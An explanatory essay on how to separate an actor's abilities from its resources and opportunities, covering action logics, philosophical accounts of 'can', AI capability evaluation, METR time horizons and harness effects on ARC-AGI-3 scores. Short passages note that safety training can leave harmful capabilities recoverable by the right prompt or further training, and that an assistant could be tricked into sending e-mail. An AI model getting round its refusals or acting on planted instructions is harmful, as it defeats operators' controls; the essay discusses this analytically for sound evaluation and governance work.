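# What agents can do alone and together: abilities, resources and joint capability

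## Abilities, resources and what an actor can do

What an actor can do depends on both the actor's abilities and the resources available. A surgeon without an operating theatre cannot remove an appendix, and neither can an administrator who has a theatre but lacks surgical skill. Philosophers of action, logicians and computer scientists have all tried to separate abilities from resources, the computer scientists because a plan fails if it assigns a task to an actor who cannot do it. The question gets harder with several actors, because a group can sometimes do what none of its members can do alone. To judge whether this is true of a particular group, one has to know which abilities and resources each member contributes.

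### The basic terms

An *actor* (or *agent*) is a person, organisation, robot or AI system that can choose and carry out actions.

An actor's *abilities* are its own knowledge and skills. A baker who knows how to make bread keeps that ability on holiday, even without an oven. Knowing what to do is not always enough to do it. In *A Logic of Capabilities*, van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer (1993) describe a runner who knows that running fastest will win him the Olympic 100 metres, and who also knows what "run fastest" means. Bob Moore's earlier theory of knowledge and action would imply that he can win. They object, surely rightly, that he must also be physically able to run that fast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restricts the word "ability" to powers that relate an agent to an action, so speaking French is an ability and understanding French is not. The definition above is wider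 and includes understanding French, since anyone who translates a French letter uses that understanding.

A *resource* is an external asset that an actor can draw on, such as money, tools, computing time, data or access rights. The baker's resources are her flour, her oven and the key to the bakery. Turning a resource into a result is called *conversion*, and it takes ability, so someone who cannot bake cannot turn the flour into bread.

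An *opportunity* is a set of circumstances outside the actor that permits the action at a given time. The baker has one tonight if the electricity is on. Elster (2015), in *Constraints*, describes what an agent could do with just two terms, opportunities and abilities. Treating resources as a third term is useful when there are several actors, because one actor can lend another a resource, such as an oven or a key, but not an opportunity, such as the power being on.

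An actor has a *capability* when it can perform a stated action now, with the abilities and resources the action needs. At four in the morning, with flour in the store, the baker is capable of baking forty loaves by seven. The word "now" means that the actor must also have the opportunity to act. During a power cut the baker cannot bake, although she still has her skill, flour and oven. Where nothing suggests an obstacle such as a power cut, an assessor can assume the opportunity exists and look at abilities and resources.

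A *joint capability* is the capability of a *coalition*, which is any set of actors considered together, whether or not they are organised. Some joint capabilities are for actions that no member can perform alone. *The Logic of Resources and Capabilities* (Bílková, Greco and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which two teaching assistants, Carl and Dan, must grade a pile of homework with one exercise in proof theory and one in model theory. Carl can only correct the proof theory and Dan only the model theory, so neither can finish alone. They split the pile in half, each corrects his exercise in one half, and then they swap halves and do the same again. To derive formally that the grading gets done, Bílková and colleagues also have to assume that each assistant does whatever he is able to do, which they concede would be unsound in many settings. Without that assumption, the example shows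 only that Carl and Dan can finish the grading together, which is enough for a joint capability.

### A conjunction and not a sum

"Abilities plus resources" is handy shorthand, but the "plus" misleads anyone who takes it literally. Suppose an action needs an amount $n_k$ of each item $k$ on a list, and the actor has $h_k$ of it. For a skill that an actor either has or lacks, both numbers are 0 or 1. The actor then meets the requirements if

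$$h_k \ge n_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

and a shortfall in any one item is enough to fail. Adding the items up would let a surplus of one pay for a shortage of another. Say that ten loaves need baking skill (1) and 5 kilos of flour. A man with no skill and 50 kilos of flour has a total of 50 against a required 6, and would pass with ease. He still cannot bake.

Money is the difficult case because it can give people access to skills they lack. Someone who reads no Portuguese can get a Portuguese contract translated by Friday if she can pay a translator who is free this week. She still lacks the skill, but her money has brought in someone who has it. Hiring is also an action with its own requirements. A translator must be available in time and at a price she can afford, and she must be able to tell a competent translator from a fraud. If any of these is missing, more money may not help.

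Hiring others changes what an actor is capable of. Cholvy, Garion and Saurel point out in *Notion de capacité dans un contexte multi-agents* that "Jean can paint the door" may mean either that Jean can do the painting himself or that he can get the door painted, for instance by giving the job to others. If Jean is rich but clumsy, he can get the door painted, but he can't paint it himself unless he pays for lessons and has the time to take them.

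### What other authors mean by the same words

In ordinary speech, "can" has several meanings. As Cholvy and colleagues note, "I can open the door" may mean that I have the strength and the know-how, that the door is unlocked, or that I am allowed to open it. Permission in this last sense is not part of capability, because people can do things they are not allowed to do. An access right counts as a resource only where it lets an actor do something that would otherwise be impossible for them, as a password does.

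The technical literature has not settled on a vocabulary either. In *Action theories*, a survey of the logics of action, Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018) report that the notion of a merely potential action is called "ability", "capability", "opportunity" and "power", with overlapping meanings. They use "ability" as the umbrella term. That is reasonable in a survey, but an assessor who does the same loses the distinction between a missing skill and a missing tool.

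In the 1990s a group at Utrecht built a logic around the pairing of ability with opportunity. For van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer, in *Formalising Abilities and Opportunities of Agents* (1998), ability is the complex of physical, mental and moral capacities internal to an agent, a definition they take from the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Opportunity is external, and often no more than the absence of anything that would get in the way. Their models record the two separately. For each agent, action and state of the world, one function gives the state that results if the agent performs the action, or nothing at all if the agent has no opportunity to. Another function gives a plain yes or no for the ability. They then define the *practical possibility* for agent $i$ to bring about a result $\varphi$ by action $\alpha$ as

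$$\mathrm{PracPoss}_i(\alpha,\varphi) \;=\; \langle do_i(\alpha)\rangle\varphi \,\wedge\, A_i\alpha .$$

This formula is also a conjunction, with two parts joined by a logical "and". The left-hand part means that $i$ has the opportunity to do $\alpha$ and that $\varphi$ will result. The right-hand part, $A_i\alpha$, means that $i$ has the ability to do $\alpha$.

For an action with several steps, a verdict on ability alone may not mean much if circumstances block an early step. Van Linder and colleagues give the example of a caged lion that is able to eat a zebra but never gets the opportunity. An agent has the ability to perform two actions in sequence if it can do the first and, in the state that results, can do the second. The lion never eats the zebra, so there is no resulting state, and the logicians have to stipulate what it could do afterwards. If they stipulate that it could do anything,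 the lion has the ability to eat a zebra and then fly to the moon. If they stipulate that it could not do anything, the lion lacks even the ability to eat a zebra and then do nothing. Practical possibility avoids both absurd results because it also requires opportunity, so the lion has no practical possibility of either sequence.

In 1993 the same three authors required of every model that an agent with the ability for an action also have the opportunity for it, and called this "a very desirable property". Their 1998 paper rejects the requirement because it ties ability to opportunity in a way they find unacceptable. The later view seems clearly better, because the requirement rules out cases like the caged lion, which has an ability but no opportunity to use it, and these are most of the cases in which anyone would want the distinction.

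Van Linder and colleagues use "Can" in an even stronger sense, in which an agent "can" bring about a result by an action if it *knows* that it has the practical possibility. They reason that nobody expects an agent to act on a possibility it is unaware of. Herzig and Lorini also use knowledge operators to distinguish "capability" from "power". Capability as defined above does not require this knowledge. For example, someone who has forgotten about a spare key in her coat pocket still has the key, whether or not she will think of using it.

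Writers also disagree about whether an ability can exist for one occasion only. The lecture slides *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* reproduce a passage in which Kenny holds that abilities are inherently general, and contrast it with the logician Brown's remark that a person may be able to act on an opportunity that comes only once. Kenny's example, which Herzig and colleagues retell, is an expert dart player who usually hits the bullseye when he tries under normal conditions. A layman who hits it once has not shown that he has the ability in this sense. The two views are compatible if ability is general and capability applies to a particular occasion. The expert has his ability all year, and he is capable of hitting the bullseye now if he has a dart.

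Cholvy and colleagues draw finer distinctions, intended for allocating tasks. *Competence* is the know-how for an action. An agent has the *theoretical ability* to act if it is competent and in a fit state, which may mean not being tired for a human, or being in working order for a robot. It has the *ability* if the action is also possible, as sanding is only when a sander is available. They tested these definitions in a small computer program about a door. Agent *a* can sand and paint, *b* can only paint, and the two together can lift the door. Painting uses up the paint, and lifting tires whoever does it. After *a* has painted once, it still has the theoretical ability to paint but not the ability, because the paint is gone. If *a* lifts the door instead, it lacks even the theoretical ability to paint, although the paint is still there. The pair can therefore paint and then lift the door,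 but not in the reverse order.

This scheme does not record which agent owns a resource, a limit that matters for coalitions. In the program, the sander and the paint either exist for everyone or do not exist. Van Linder and colleagues have no separate category for resources either, so a sander would have to be classed as an opportunity. Bílková and colleagues record which agent has which resource, but their terms are almost the reverse of those defined above. They call an agent "capable" of a result if it could bring the result about *whenever* it had the resource, and "able" once it actually has the resource. By their definitions, a baker without flour is capable of making bread but not able to.

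The table gives the nearest equivalents. They are approximate, above all for "opportunity", which covers more in van Linder and colleagues' usage.

| Work | Word used there | Meaning there | Nearest term as defined above |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Hoek and colleagues | capability, ability | physical and mental power to do the action | ability |
| van Linder and colleagues | ability | capacities internal to the agent | ability |
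| van Linder and colleagues | opportunity | circumstances permit the action | opportunity, together with resources |
| van Linder and colleagues | practical possibility | ability and opportunity, with the intended result | capability |
| Cholvy and colleagues | competence | know-how | ability |
| Cholvy and colleagues | theoretical ability | know-how, in an agent fit to use it | ability that the actor is fit to use |
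| Cholvy and colleagues | ability | theoretical ability, and the action is possible | capability |
| Bílková and colleagues | capability | could bring about the result whenever it had the resource | ability |
| Bílková and colleagues | ability | can bring about the result, for instance with the resource in hand | capability |

A reader therefore needs to know whose definitions the sentence "the agent has the capability but not the ability" uses before drawing any conclusion from it.

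### An example with three actors

Suppose a hospital keeps 200 patient records, all in Tamil, in a restricted archive. The action is to produce a checked statistical summary of these records within 24 hours. This requires two abilities, statistics and reading Tamil, and two resources, access to the archive and 8 processor-hours of computing time (a processor-hour is one processor running for one hour). Three people might do it. The archive and the computers are open throughout the 24 hours to those with the right to use them, so the opportunity exists.

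| | Statistics | Reads Tamil | Archive access | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The action needs** | yes | yes | yes | 8 |
| Ana | yes | no | no | 5 |
| Ben | no | yes | no | 4 |
| Cy | no | no | yes | 2 |

Ana knows statistics, but she cannot read or access the records and is 3 processor-hours short. Ben could read the records if he had them, but he has no access to them, knows no statistics, and has only half the required computing time. Cy can fetch the records from the archive but can neither read nor analyse them, and is 6 processor-hours short. Each meets exactly one of the four requirements in full, so none of them is capable of the action alone.

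The shortfalls differ in kind. With another 100 processor-hours, Ana would have enough computing time, but she still could not produce a summary because she would have no access to the records and no way of reading them.

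## Stating the action and the standard of success

The verdicts on Ana, Ben and Cy depend on how one states the action. If the summary covered only 100 records, and half the records took half the computing, Ben's 4 processor-hours would be enough. If there were no deadline, Ana could learn Tamil. A sentence like "Ana can analyse patient records" has no definite truth value until someone specifies what she has to do, by when, under what conditions, and how reliably she has to succeed.

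The philosopher David Lewis and the linguist Angelika Kratzer developed an influential account of what "can" means, on which the truth of a "can" sentence depends on which facts the speaker holds fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, whose bicycle a thief has taken. She can ride it if the speaker holds fixed only her legs and her sense of balance, but not if the speaker also holds fixed the theft. Critics find it odd that Jane's abilities should depend on what other people are interested in. They have a point if the account is meant to describe her abilities, but it works well as an account of sentences about them. An assessor can avoid the dispute by writing down which facts they hold fixed.

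In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin show how much a tester must specify. They imagine testing whether Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The tester has to choose the vases and decide what counts as a right answer. She also has to settle the lighting, how long Kevin may look, and whether he may pick a vase up and feel the glaze. If she uses Yuan dynasty vases instead, his score is evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike.

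### General and specific ability

A trained pianist in a room without a piano can play the piano in one sense and not in another. She has the *general ability* to play, which she keeps wherever she goes, but she lacks the *specific ability* because she is not in a position to play now. In the terms defined earlier, general ability is "ability", and specific ability is close to "capability".

Philosophers disagree about whether general or specific ability is more basic. Some hold that a specific ability is a general ability plus something further, such as an opportunity. John Maier suggests instead that to have a general ability is to have the specific ability across a certain range of circumstances. An assessor does not have to choose between these views, but Maier's explains why a single performance is poor evidence of a general ability.

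An agent can also have the specific ability without the general one. Suppose Kevin has memorised every vase that passes through one auction house. As Harding and Sharadin note, the auctioneer could employ him to detect forgeries there, although he could not tell whether a vase he had never seen was a forgery.

Even a claim about general ability needs to state the conditions in which the agent can use it. A tennis player who can serve only in still air on a well-kept court has a general ability to serve, since she keeps it when she is miles from any court. But she could use it only in a narrow range of conditions, which "she can serve" leaves out.

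### Success on trying

The best-known philosophical theory of ability is the *conditional analysis*:

$$S \text{ can do } A \iff \text{if } S \text{ tried to do } A,\ S \text{ would do } A.$$

It gets most ordinary cases right. It also explains how people can have abilities they are not using, since the pianist would play if she sat down at a piano and tried.

In 1968, Keith Lehrer gave the counterexample of a man with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. Someone offers him a bowl of them. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, because nothing is wrong with his arm, but he cannot bring himself to make that choice. Under the analysis, he is therefore able to take a sweet, but it seems he isn't. Some defenders reply that the analysis covers only non-psychological ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers that the ordinary notion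 of ability includes psychological requirements too, which seems right. Anyone who needs the man to take a sweet has to consider his aversion, even if a doctor testing his arm can ignore it.

In other counterexamples, someone has an ability even though it is false that she would succeed if she tried. Suppose a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. She surely had the ability to make it, but she tried and failed. A defender can reply that she kept her general ability and lacked only the specific ability on that occasion. But if every failed attempt shows that the actor lacked the specific ability, nobody can ever be in a position to do something, try to do it, and fail.

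Romy Jaster's *success view* (2020) deals with the golfer more neatly. In simplified form, the view is that an agent has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to act. A golfer who would sink 95 of 100 such putts has the ability even though she missed today. The view does not help with the sweets, because the man succeeds in every situation in which he intends to take one.

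Mandelkern and colleagues proposed a different amendment in 2017 to handle the man with the aversion. An agent can do $A$ if some action is *practically available* to him and he would do $A$ if he tried to do that action. Presumably the man has no such action available. But they do not explain what makes an action available, and availability looks rather like ability itself. An assessor can still use both amendments without a finished theory, by asking whether the actor is able to make the attempt and what share of attempts would succeed.

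### What "trying" means for a machine-learning model

It is not obvious that a language model tries to do anything. Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis without assuming that models have a will. In their version, a model "tries" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. The model is capable of the task if, under some set of background conditions, such as a particular wording of the prompt, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

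They propose a behavioural test for trying. The output should change when the tester alters something that matters to the task, and stay the same when she alters something that doesn't. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked what 23 + 34 is. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and rewording the question as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. If the prompt had first told the model to output 57 whatever the question, it would give the same correct answer, but changing 23 to 24 would make no difference. In that case, its answer would be no evidence that it can add.

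Real evaluations have the same problem. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether a set of premises entails a conclusion. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that simple rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, explained much of the score. BERT did worse on examples they wrote to make these rules fail. Another group found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions, so its answers were weak evidence about its causal reasoning.

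Harding and Sharadin turn their definition into a procedure. The evaluator writes many test questions and runs the model on them under several sets of background conditions. She then discards every output that was not an attempt, using a criterion she fixed in advance, and calculates the success rate among the rest. If that rate is reliably high under at least one set of conditions, the model has the capability.

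Discarding refusals can change a model's success rate a good deal. Suppose a model gets 100 requests, attempts 40, refuses the rest, and succeeds 36 times. Its success rate is 90% when it tries and 36% overall. The 90% is more useful for judging the risk of misuse, because users may find ways around the refusals, while the 36% is more useful to someone who needs the work done now with the same prompts. Harding and Sharadin suggest reporting how often a model tries as a separate figure, and they warn against drawing conclusions when it tries on only a narrow range of questions.

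Harding and Sharadin also apply the distinction to safety training, in which developers often fine-tune models on human ratings so that the models refuse harmful requests. They argue that this usually leaves the capability in place and makes the model less likely to comply, since the right prompt or a little further training can bring the behaviour back.

But if the training worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to try, we would naturally say that it had removed the ability, even though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. The red sweets case raises the same problem, and Harding and Sharadin can solve it in the same way, by requiring that some suitable action be practically available. For a model that outputs text, they measure availability by the probability that it produces a text that counts as performing the action. No one offers a comparable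 measure for the man with the sweets, but this one makes availability a matter of degree, so someone has to choose a cut-off.

If an external content filter blocks every harmful output before a user can see it, then on Harding and Sharadin's view the model keeps its generic ability and lacks only the ability specific to that deployment, much like the pianist without a piano. A claim about ability may therefore be true of the model but false of the product that people can use today.

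### Why "can" means more than "possibly will"

Other philosophers and logicians analyse ability as a kind of possibility. On this approach, an agent can do $A$ if she does $A$ in some *possible world*, a complete way things could have been, that meets a further condition. The condition might be, for example, that the world has the same past and the same laws of nature as ours. In 1975 Anthony Kenny objected that ability would then have to obey the logical laws of possibility, and that it breaks two of them. With $\Diamond$ for "it is possible that", they are:

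$$A \to \Diamond A \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Diamond(A \lor B) \to (\Diamond A \lor \Diamond B).$$

The first law is that whatever happens is possible. Ability does not follow this law, because Kenny's lucky dart player hit the bullseye without having the ability to do so.

The objection to the second law uses a pack of cards. Kenny can pick out, on request, a card that is either red or black, because every card is one or the other. He cannot pick out a red card on request, or a black one (the pack is presumably face down). Yet if ability is possibility, he must be able to do one of the two. There must be a possible world in which he picks a card that is red or black, and the card in that world is one or the other. If it is red, he picks a red card in some possible world, so he is able to pick one. The same reasoning applies if it is black.

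The dart player is the easier case to answer. A defender can adopt a system of modal logic that does not contain the first law, such as the weak system K. The defender can also accept, as Alfred Mele does, that "able" has two senses. In the *simple* sense, people are able to do whatever they in fact do, including roll a six with a fair die. An *intentional* ability also requires some control over the result, and the dart player has little or none.

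A weaker logic does not help with the cards, because the second law is provable even in K. Mark Brown responds by using *sets* of possible worlds. Roughly, an agent can do $A$ if she has an option where $A$ happens in every world the option might lead to. Drawing a card might lead to worlds with a red card and worlds with a black one. In all of them the card is red or black, so Kenny can draw a red-or-black card. He has no option that leads only to red cards or only to black ones, so he cannot draw either colour on request. We could also return to conditionals. Kenny would succeed if he tried to draw a red-or-black card, but it does not follow that he would draw a red card if he tried to, or a black card if he tried to.

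Requiring success in *every* world is too strict for the golfer, who sometimes misses. Later versions of Brown's idea require the agent to succeed reliably enough across nearby worlds, which means someone has to decide how much reliability is enough.

The standard of success has to be well above the rate that luck alone would give. Half the cards in a pack are red, so someone who tries to draw a red card succeeds 50% of the time. Under a 50% standard, she would count as able to draw a red card on request, and a black one too. An 80% standard rules out both abilities. A 50% standard can still suit other actions. Someone typing at random would practically never produce a working program, so a programmer who succeeds half the time has real skill.

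### What a reliability threshold does

The effect of the threshold is easy to see in the *time horizon*, a measure of AI models that the research group METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR estimates how long human experts need for each of a large set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. Task length here means the time a human expert needs, and the model may finish much faster.

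*Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80% on METR's original set of tasks. The claim "Claude Opus 4.5 can do one-hour software tasks" is therefore true if the standard is 50% success and false if it is 80%.

The two figures are enough to work out roughly what other standards would give. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, which means that the odds of success at a task of length $t$ are

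$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 27 minutes $p$ is 0.8 and the odds are 4, so $\beta$ comes out at about 0.58. The predicted success rate on a one-hour task is then about 71%. The 90% horizon would be about 7 minutes, and the 99% horizon about 7 seconds. Nobody should take that last number as a measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% figure, because measuring one would take many more tasks, very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

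The threshold can also change how two models compare. According to a forum comment relaying METR's results (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is more than twice as long, but its 80% horizon is practically the same, and METR (2026) cautions against caring whether a model is 10% above the previous best.

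A success rate can also mean two things. If a model succeeds at half of all two-hour tasks, it might always succeed at half of them and never at the others, or it might have an even chance at each one. METR found a mixture for GPT-5. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone interested in one particular task would learn more from repeated attempts at it than from the average.

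The kind of task matters at least as much as the threshold. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for these tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that few of the tasks punish mistakes and none involve other agents. He concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. That seems too harsh, since the results are good evidence about similar tasks. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the 80% success horizon on OpenAI's real internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

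Newer models have much longer horizons, but the estimates are much less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours at 50% success for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the task set contains few very long tasks and many of the human completion times for those tasks are guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

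Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time humans need rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls in that range, so it is probably less precise than it looks. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that if these times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

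### The standard for the hospital summary

The standard for the hospital's summary is 80% success. An actor or coalition is capable of the action if it is able to make the attempt and at least 80 of 100 runs of the same 24 hours would end with a checked summary that agrees with the records. Each run has the same 200 records, people and resources, and the archive and computers stay open throughout. The choice of 80% is partly arbitrary, and a hospital that used the summary to set drug doses would want a much higher figure.

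Ana, Ben and Cy would each fail even a much lower standard alone. But the exact figure matters when they act together, because each can make mistakes and the risks combine.

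## Separating an actor's own abilities from the resources it draws on

Before considering what Ana, Ben and Cy can do together, we need to separate each person's abilities from the resources they use. The hospital table lists Ana's knowledge of statistics alongside her 5 processor-hours, but if the hospital closed her computer account, she would lose only the hours. The difference matters whenever a group changes, because people take their abilities with them when they leave, while the resources they used may stay available to others.

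### Four questions for each input

Four questions sort most inputs:

1. Does the input go with the actor when the actor moves?
2. Can someone else withdraw it?
3. Does using it use it up?
4. Can several actors use it at once, or copy it?

"Moving" here means arriving at another hospital without bringing anything along. "Withdrawing" means taking the input away while leaving the actor unchanged. A blow to the head could make Ben lose his Tamil, but that wouldn't count as withdrawing it, because the blow would change Ben. Closing Cy's login does count, because the hospital can do it without changing Cy.

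An input is an ability if it moves with the actor and nobody can withdraw it. Otherwise it is a resource. How much a group can do with an input depends on whether use consumes it and whether several actors can share it, but neither affects whether it is an ability or a resource.

| | Moves with the person? | Can someone else withdraw it? | Does use consume it? | Can several people use it at once? |
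|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's statistics | yes | no | no | no, though she can teach it |
| Ben's Tamil | yes | no | no | no, though he can teach it |
| Cy's archive access | no | yes | no | no, but he can copy the records he fetches |
| Processor-hours | no | yes | yes | no |

### Owning, having access and having permission

The hospital owns the records, but Cy can open the archive and has permission to do so. If he told Ana his password, she would have access without permission. A new archivist whose login doesn't work yet has permission but no access. For most actions, access is the only one of these three that affects whether someone can do the job today. Ownership affects how long the access will last, since an owner can usually end it.

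Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who study how people might lose control of AI systems, draw a similar line. They use *affordances* to mean the resources and opportunities in a system's environment through which it can affect the world, and *permissions* to mean its authorisations to use its capabilities through those affordances. Suppose an AI office assistant has an e-mail tool, but its operator wants it only to write drafts. If the mail server rejects everything the assistant tries to send, it has no access to outgoing mail. If the only barrier is a sentence in its instructions, it has access and may send a message by mistake or because someone tricked it, so an assessor should count it as capable of sending e-mail.

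A few actions do require permission, because rules define them. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) counts *authority* among the means an agent has for its mission, alongside its physical and professional capabilities, its reasoning and its social skills. One example is a police officer's authority to make arrests. A bystander who holds a thief hasn't arrested him, leaving aside citizen's arrests. An arrest therefore requires authority, which is a resource because the police force can withdraw it by suspending the officer.

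### The parts of an AI system

People often say "the model" when they mean a model and the software around it. The model itself consists of its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, and an architecture for computing with them. It usually runs inside a *harness*, a program that sends the model its input, runs the tools it calls and controls how much of its earlier work the input includes.

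With the bare model as the actor, the four questions give these answers:

| Part | Goes with the model? | Can someone else withdraw it? | Does use consume it? | Can several models use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | yes | only by changing or deleting the model | no | they can run as many copies |
| Prompt | no | yes | no | yes |
| Memory saved between sessions | no | yes | no | yes, as copies |
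| Skill files | no | yes | no | yes, as copies |
| Tools | no | yes | usually not, though calls may cost money | usually |
| Harness | no | yes | no | yes, as copies |
| Computing budget | no | yes | yes | only by dividing it |
| Permissions | no | yes | usually not | if the operator grants them to each |

For a model, only what is in the weights counts as its own ability. Retraining a model until it loses a skill is like the blow to Ben's head, and switching off its web access is like closing Cy's login. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy everything it learned in training, whereas a person can pass on a skill, such as Ben's Tamil, only by slowly teaching it.

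The term "skill file" can lead readers to mistake a resource an agent draws on for one of the agent's own abilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable procedure for a limited kind of task. It has a main document of instructions, conditions for when to apply it, and optional extras such as templates or scripts. Unlike a tool, which provides an operation such as search, a skill file explains when to search, what to do if the search fails and how to check the result. One of the survey's examples is a skill for literature reviews, in which the agent queries databases of papers, groups the results by topic and writes a summary with citations.

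Zhou and colleagues distinguish knowledge that a model absorbs in training from knowledge it obtains while running, and they place skill files in the second group. A skill file also counts as a resource under the sorting questions, despite its name, because an operator can delete it and other agents can use copies of it. Agents share skills on a large scale, and one platform in the survey offers more than 700,000 of them. Following a file's instructions still takes ability, and a weak model may fail with a file that a strong one uses well.

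### Absolute capabilities and available affordances

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues distinguish two kinds of capability in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, a paper from Apollo Research. A system's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. A chatbot saved to disk but not loaded has the absolute capability to chat but not the contextual one.

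A system's *reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with affordances it could get for itself. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but that with web access it could find a calculator and use it to add them.

Contextual capability is close to "capability" as defined earlier, and absolute capability is close to "ability". But absolute capability allows "any hypothetical set" of affordances, including one that contains the calculator, so GPT-4 would have the absolute capability for six-digit addition even if it could never do the sum itself. An assessor who wants to know which abilities are in the weights has to rule out affordances that do the difficult part of the task.

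The distinction is useful for deciding what to audit. While a model is training on a fixed body of text, it can only output predictions, although its absolute capabilities may be growing fast. If a developer later connects the finished model to the web, its weights stay the same but it can do much more. An auditor who examined only new models would miss this change. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend auditing any decision that expands a system's affordances, such as releasing it to more people, and auditing more as either absolute capabilities or affordances increase. They also favour releasing systems in stages, with an audit before each, so that trusted evaluators can estimate absolute capabilities before the public gets access.

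Auditing every expansion would be expensive, and Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that they put assurance ahead of cost. Stix and colleagues suggest steps an operator could take without an outside auditor. The operator asks whether the system needs the affordance for its task, considers every action the affordance would make possible, and then uses permissions to restrict the affordance as far as feasible.

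### One model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score compares the number of actions the player needs with the number humans need. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which built the benchmark.

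Its *Standard* harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model receives all the information it needs to solve a game, but it has to choose what to keep in visible notes, which the harness carries forward. The *Provider Adapter* harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which summarises older material in long conversations instead of cutting it off. Neither feature contains any information about the games.

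The two headline scores come from different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points. The better score was also cheaper, at about $17,000 against $26,000.

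One reading of the gap credits the model rather than its resources, on the grounds that Astra could play all along and the Standard harness hindered it. The evidence comes from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see a record of recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. A good chess player would also do badly if she forgot her plan after every move. OpenAI retains its models' reasoning both in training and in its products. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

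The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* takes the opposite view, arguing that the software around the model must have made the difference because the weights were the same in both runs. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The article concludes that an assembled system scored 99.9%, whereas the product on sale is a model. ARC Prize doesn't go that far, but it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That seems reasonable, since deciding what to write down is also a skill, and a player who was better at it would lose less when whatever it hadn't written down disappeared.

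The sorting questions help here if we separate the reasoning from its storage. The storage is a resource because the tester can withdraw it. The reasoning is Astra's own work, and the Adapter taught Astra nothing about how to play.

Other harnesses do supply that kind of knowledge. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill behind the 97.1% presumably came from the people who wrote the harness. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rejects harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings open to all users if the tester reports the settings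 and the cost.

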